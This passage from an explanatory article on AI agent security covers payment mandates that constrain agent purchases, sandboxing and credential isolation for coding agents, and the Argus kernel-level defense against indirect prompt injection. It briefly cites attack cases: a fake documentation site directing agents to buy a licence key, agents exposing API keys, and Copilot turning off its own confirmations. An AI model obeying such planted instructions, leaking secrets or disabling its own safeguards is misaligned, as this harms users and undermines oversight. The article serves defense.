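According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, when the user was present, the original version of Google's protocol used an intent mandate to record the request, a cart mandate to record approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate to cover the charge. For a purchase made in the user's absence, the intent mandate could set conditions in advance, such as the price limits, timing and item details listed in *Agents of Commerce*. The current specification uses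 a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for the money.

Unlike a blockchain signature, a mandate records the terms of the purchase, so other parties can compare the payment with them. The fake documentation site, for example, asked agents to buy a $3 licence key. A developer who had asked only for help with an error would not have signed a mandate for a purchase, so a wallet that required one would have refused the payment. If the developer had signed a mandate for any licence under $5, the payment could have gone through.

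In that case, the mandate would help mainly afterwards, because AP2 allows the parties to use it as evidence in a dispute. That could help a buyer whose agent exceeded the agreed terms, but it could hurt a buyer who signed a checkout without noticing that the seller was fraudulent, because the signature would show that they had agreed to it. Buyers also have to state their terms before they shop, and sellers and payment companies have to support the protocol. More than 60 firms backed it at launch.

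### Limits for shells

A *sandbox* is a set of restrictions that the operating system places on a program. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox in Claude Code also covers any scripts or other programs that a command starts. This matters because a person who approves a command often can't see what else it will run.

Sandboxes for coding agents usually restrict access to both files and the network, and Anthropic says an effective sandbox needs both restrictions. An agent with unlimited network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unlimited file access could do serious damage without going online. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex has no network access by default and can usually work only in the current project. The code editor Zed does not let its agent write outside the project or change the project's Git data. When the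 agent needs more access, Zed shows an approval prompt that names the privilege and gives the reason.

Sandboxing also makes approval more useful, because the user sees fewer requests. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an automated reviewer that only decides on requests that would otherwise go to a person, and doesn't loosen the sandbox.

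Credentials need their own limits, since a stolen password works from anywhere. A service can issue credentials that expire after each job. Cloudflare instead keeps the credential outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests as they leave, so the agent never holds it.

Each of these limits would have changed one of the earlier cases:

| Limit and case | Harm it would have stopped | Harm it would only have reduced | Cost to the user |
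|---|---|---|---|
| File restrictions: Claude Code reading a system file that exposed a job's keys | Reading that file | Theft of secrets stored inside the project | Granting access when a task needs other folders |
| Network restrictions: the stranger's code in the LayerX test | The download, if its source was not approved | Damage by commands that need no connection | Approving each new source of software |
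| Short-lived credentials: the altered release of Cline | Use of a token three weeks after its theft | Misuse before the token expired | Setting up a system that issues new ones |
| Credentials kept outside the agent: Gemini CLI Action revealing an API key | Disclosure of the key | Misuse of the key through the agent's own requests | Running and maintaining the extra service |
| Enforcement by the operating system: Copilot turning off its own confirmations | Forbidden commands, whatever the harness's settings | Harmful commands that the rules allow | Installing and maintaining it, and some blocked work |

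The Copilot case shows why enforcement belongs somewhere the agent can't change it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, which works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Opening a file, starting a program or making a connection requires a request to the kernel, and Argus compares each request with the user's task. If a request doesn't fit, Argus stops the program that made it and tells the agent, which can continue with the rest of its work.

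Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks in a benchmark built by its developers, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The operating system enforces Argus's decisions reliably, but software must still infer from the user's request which actions the task allows. A fixed rule that bans all network access is more predictable, but it blocks many things a programmer needs.

Some sandboxes, including Codex's, don't cover the agent's connectors. A user who adds a connector that runs commands has to check whether it has limits of its own, and the approval prompt for the installation may not include this information.
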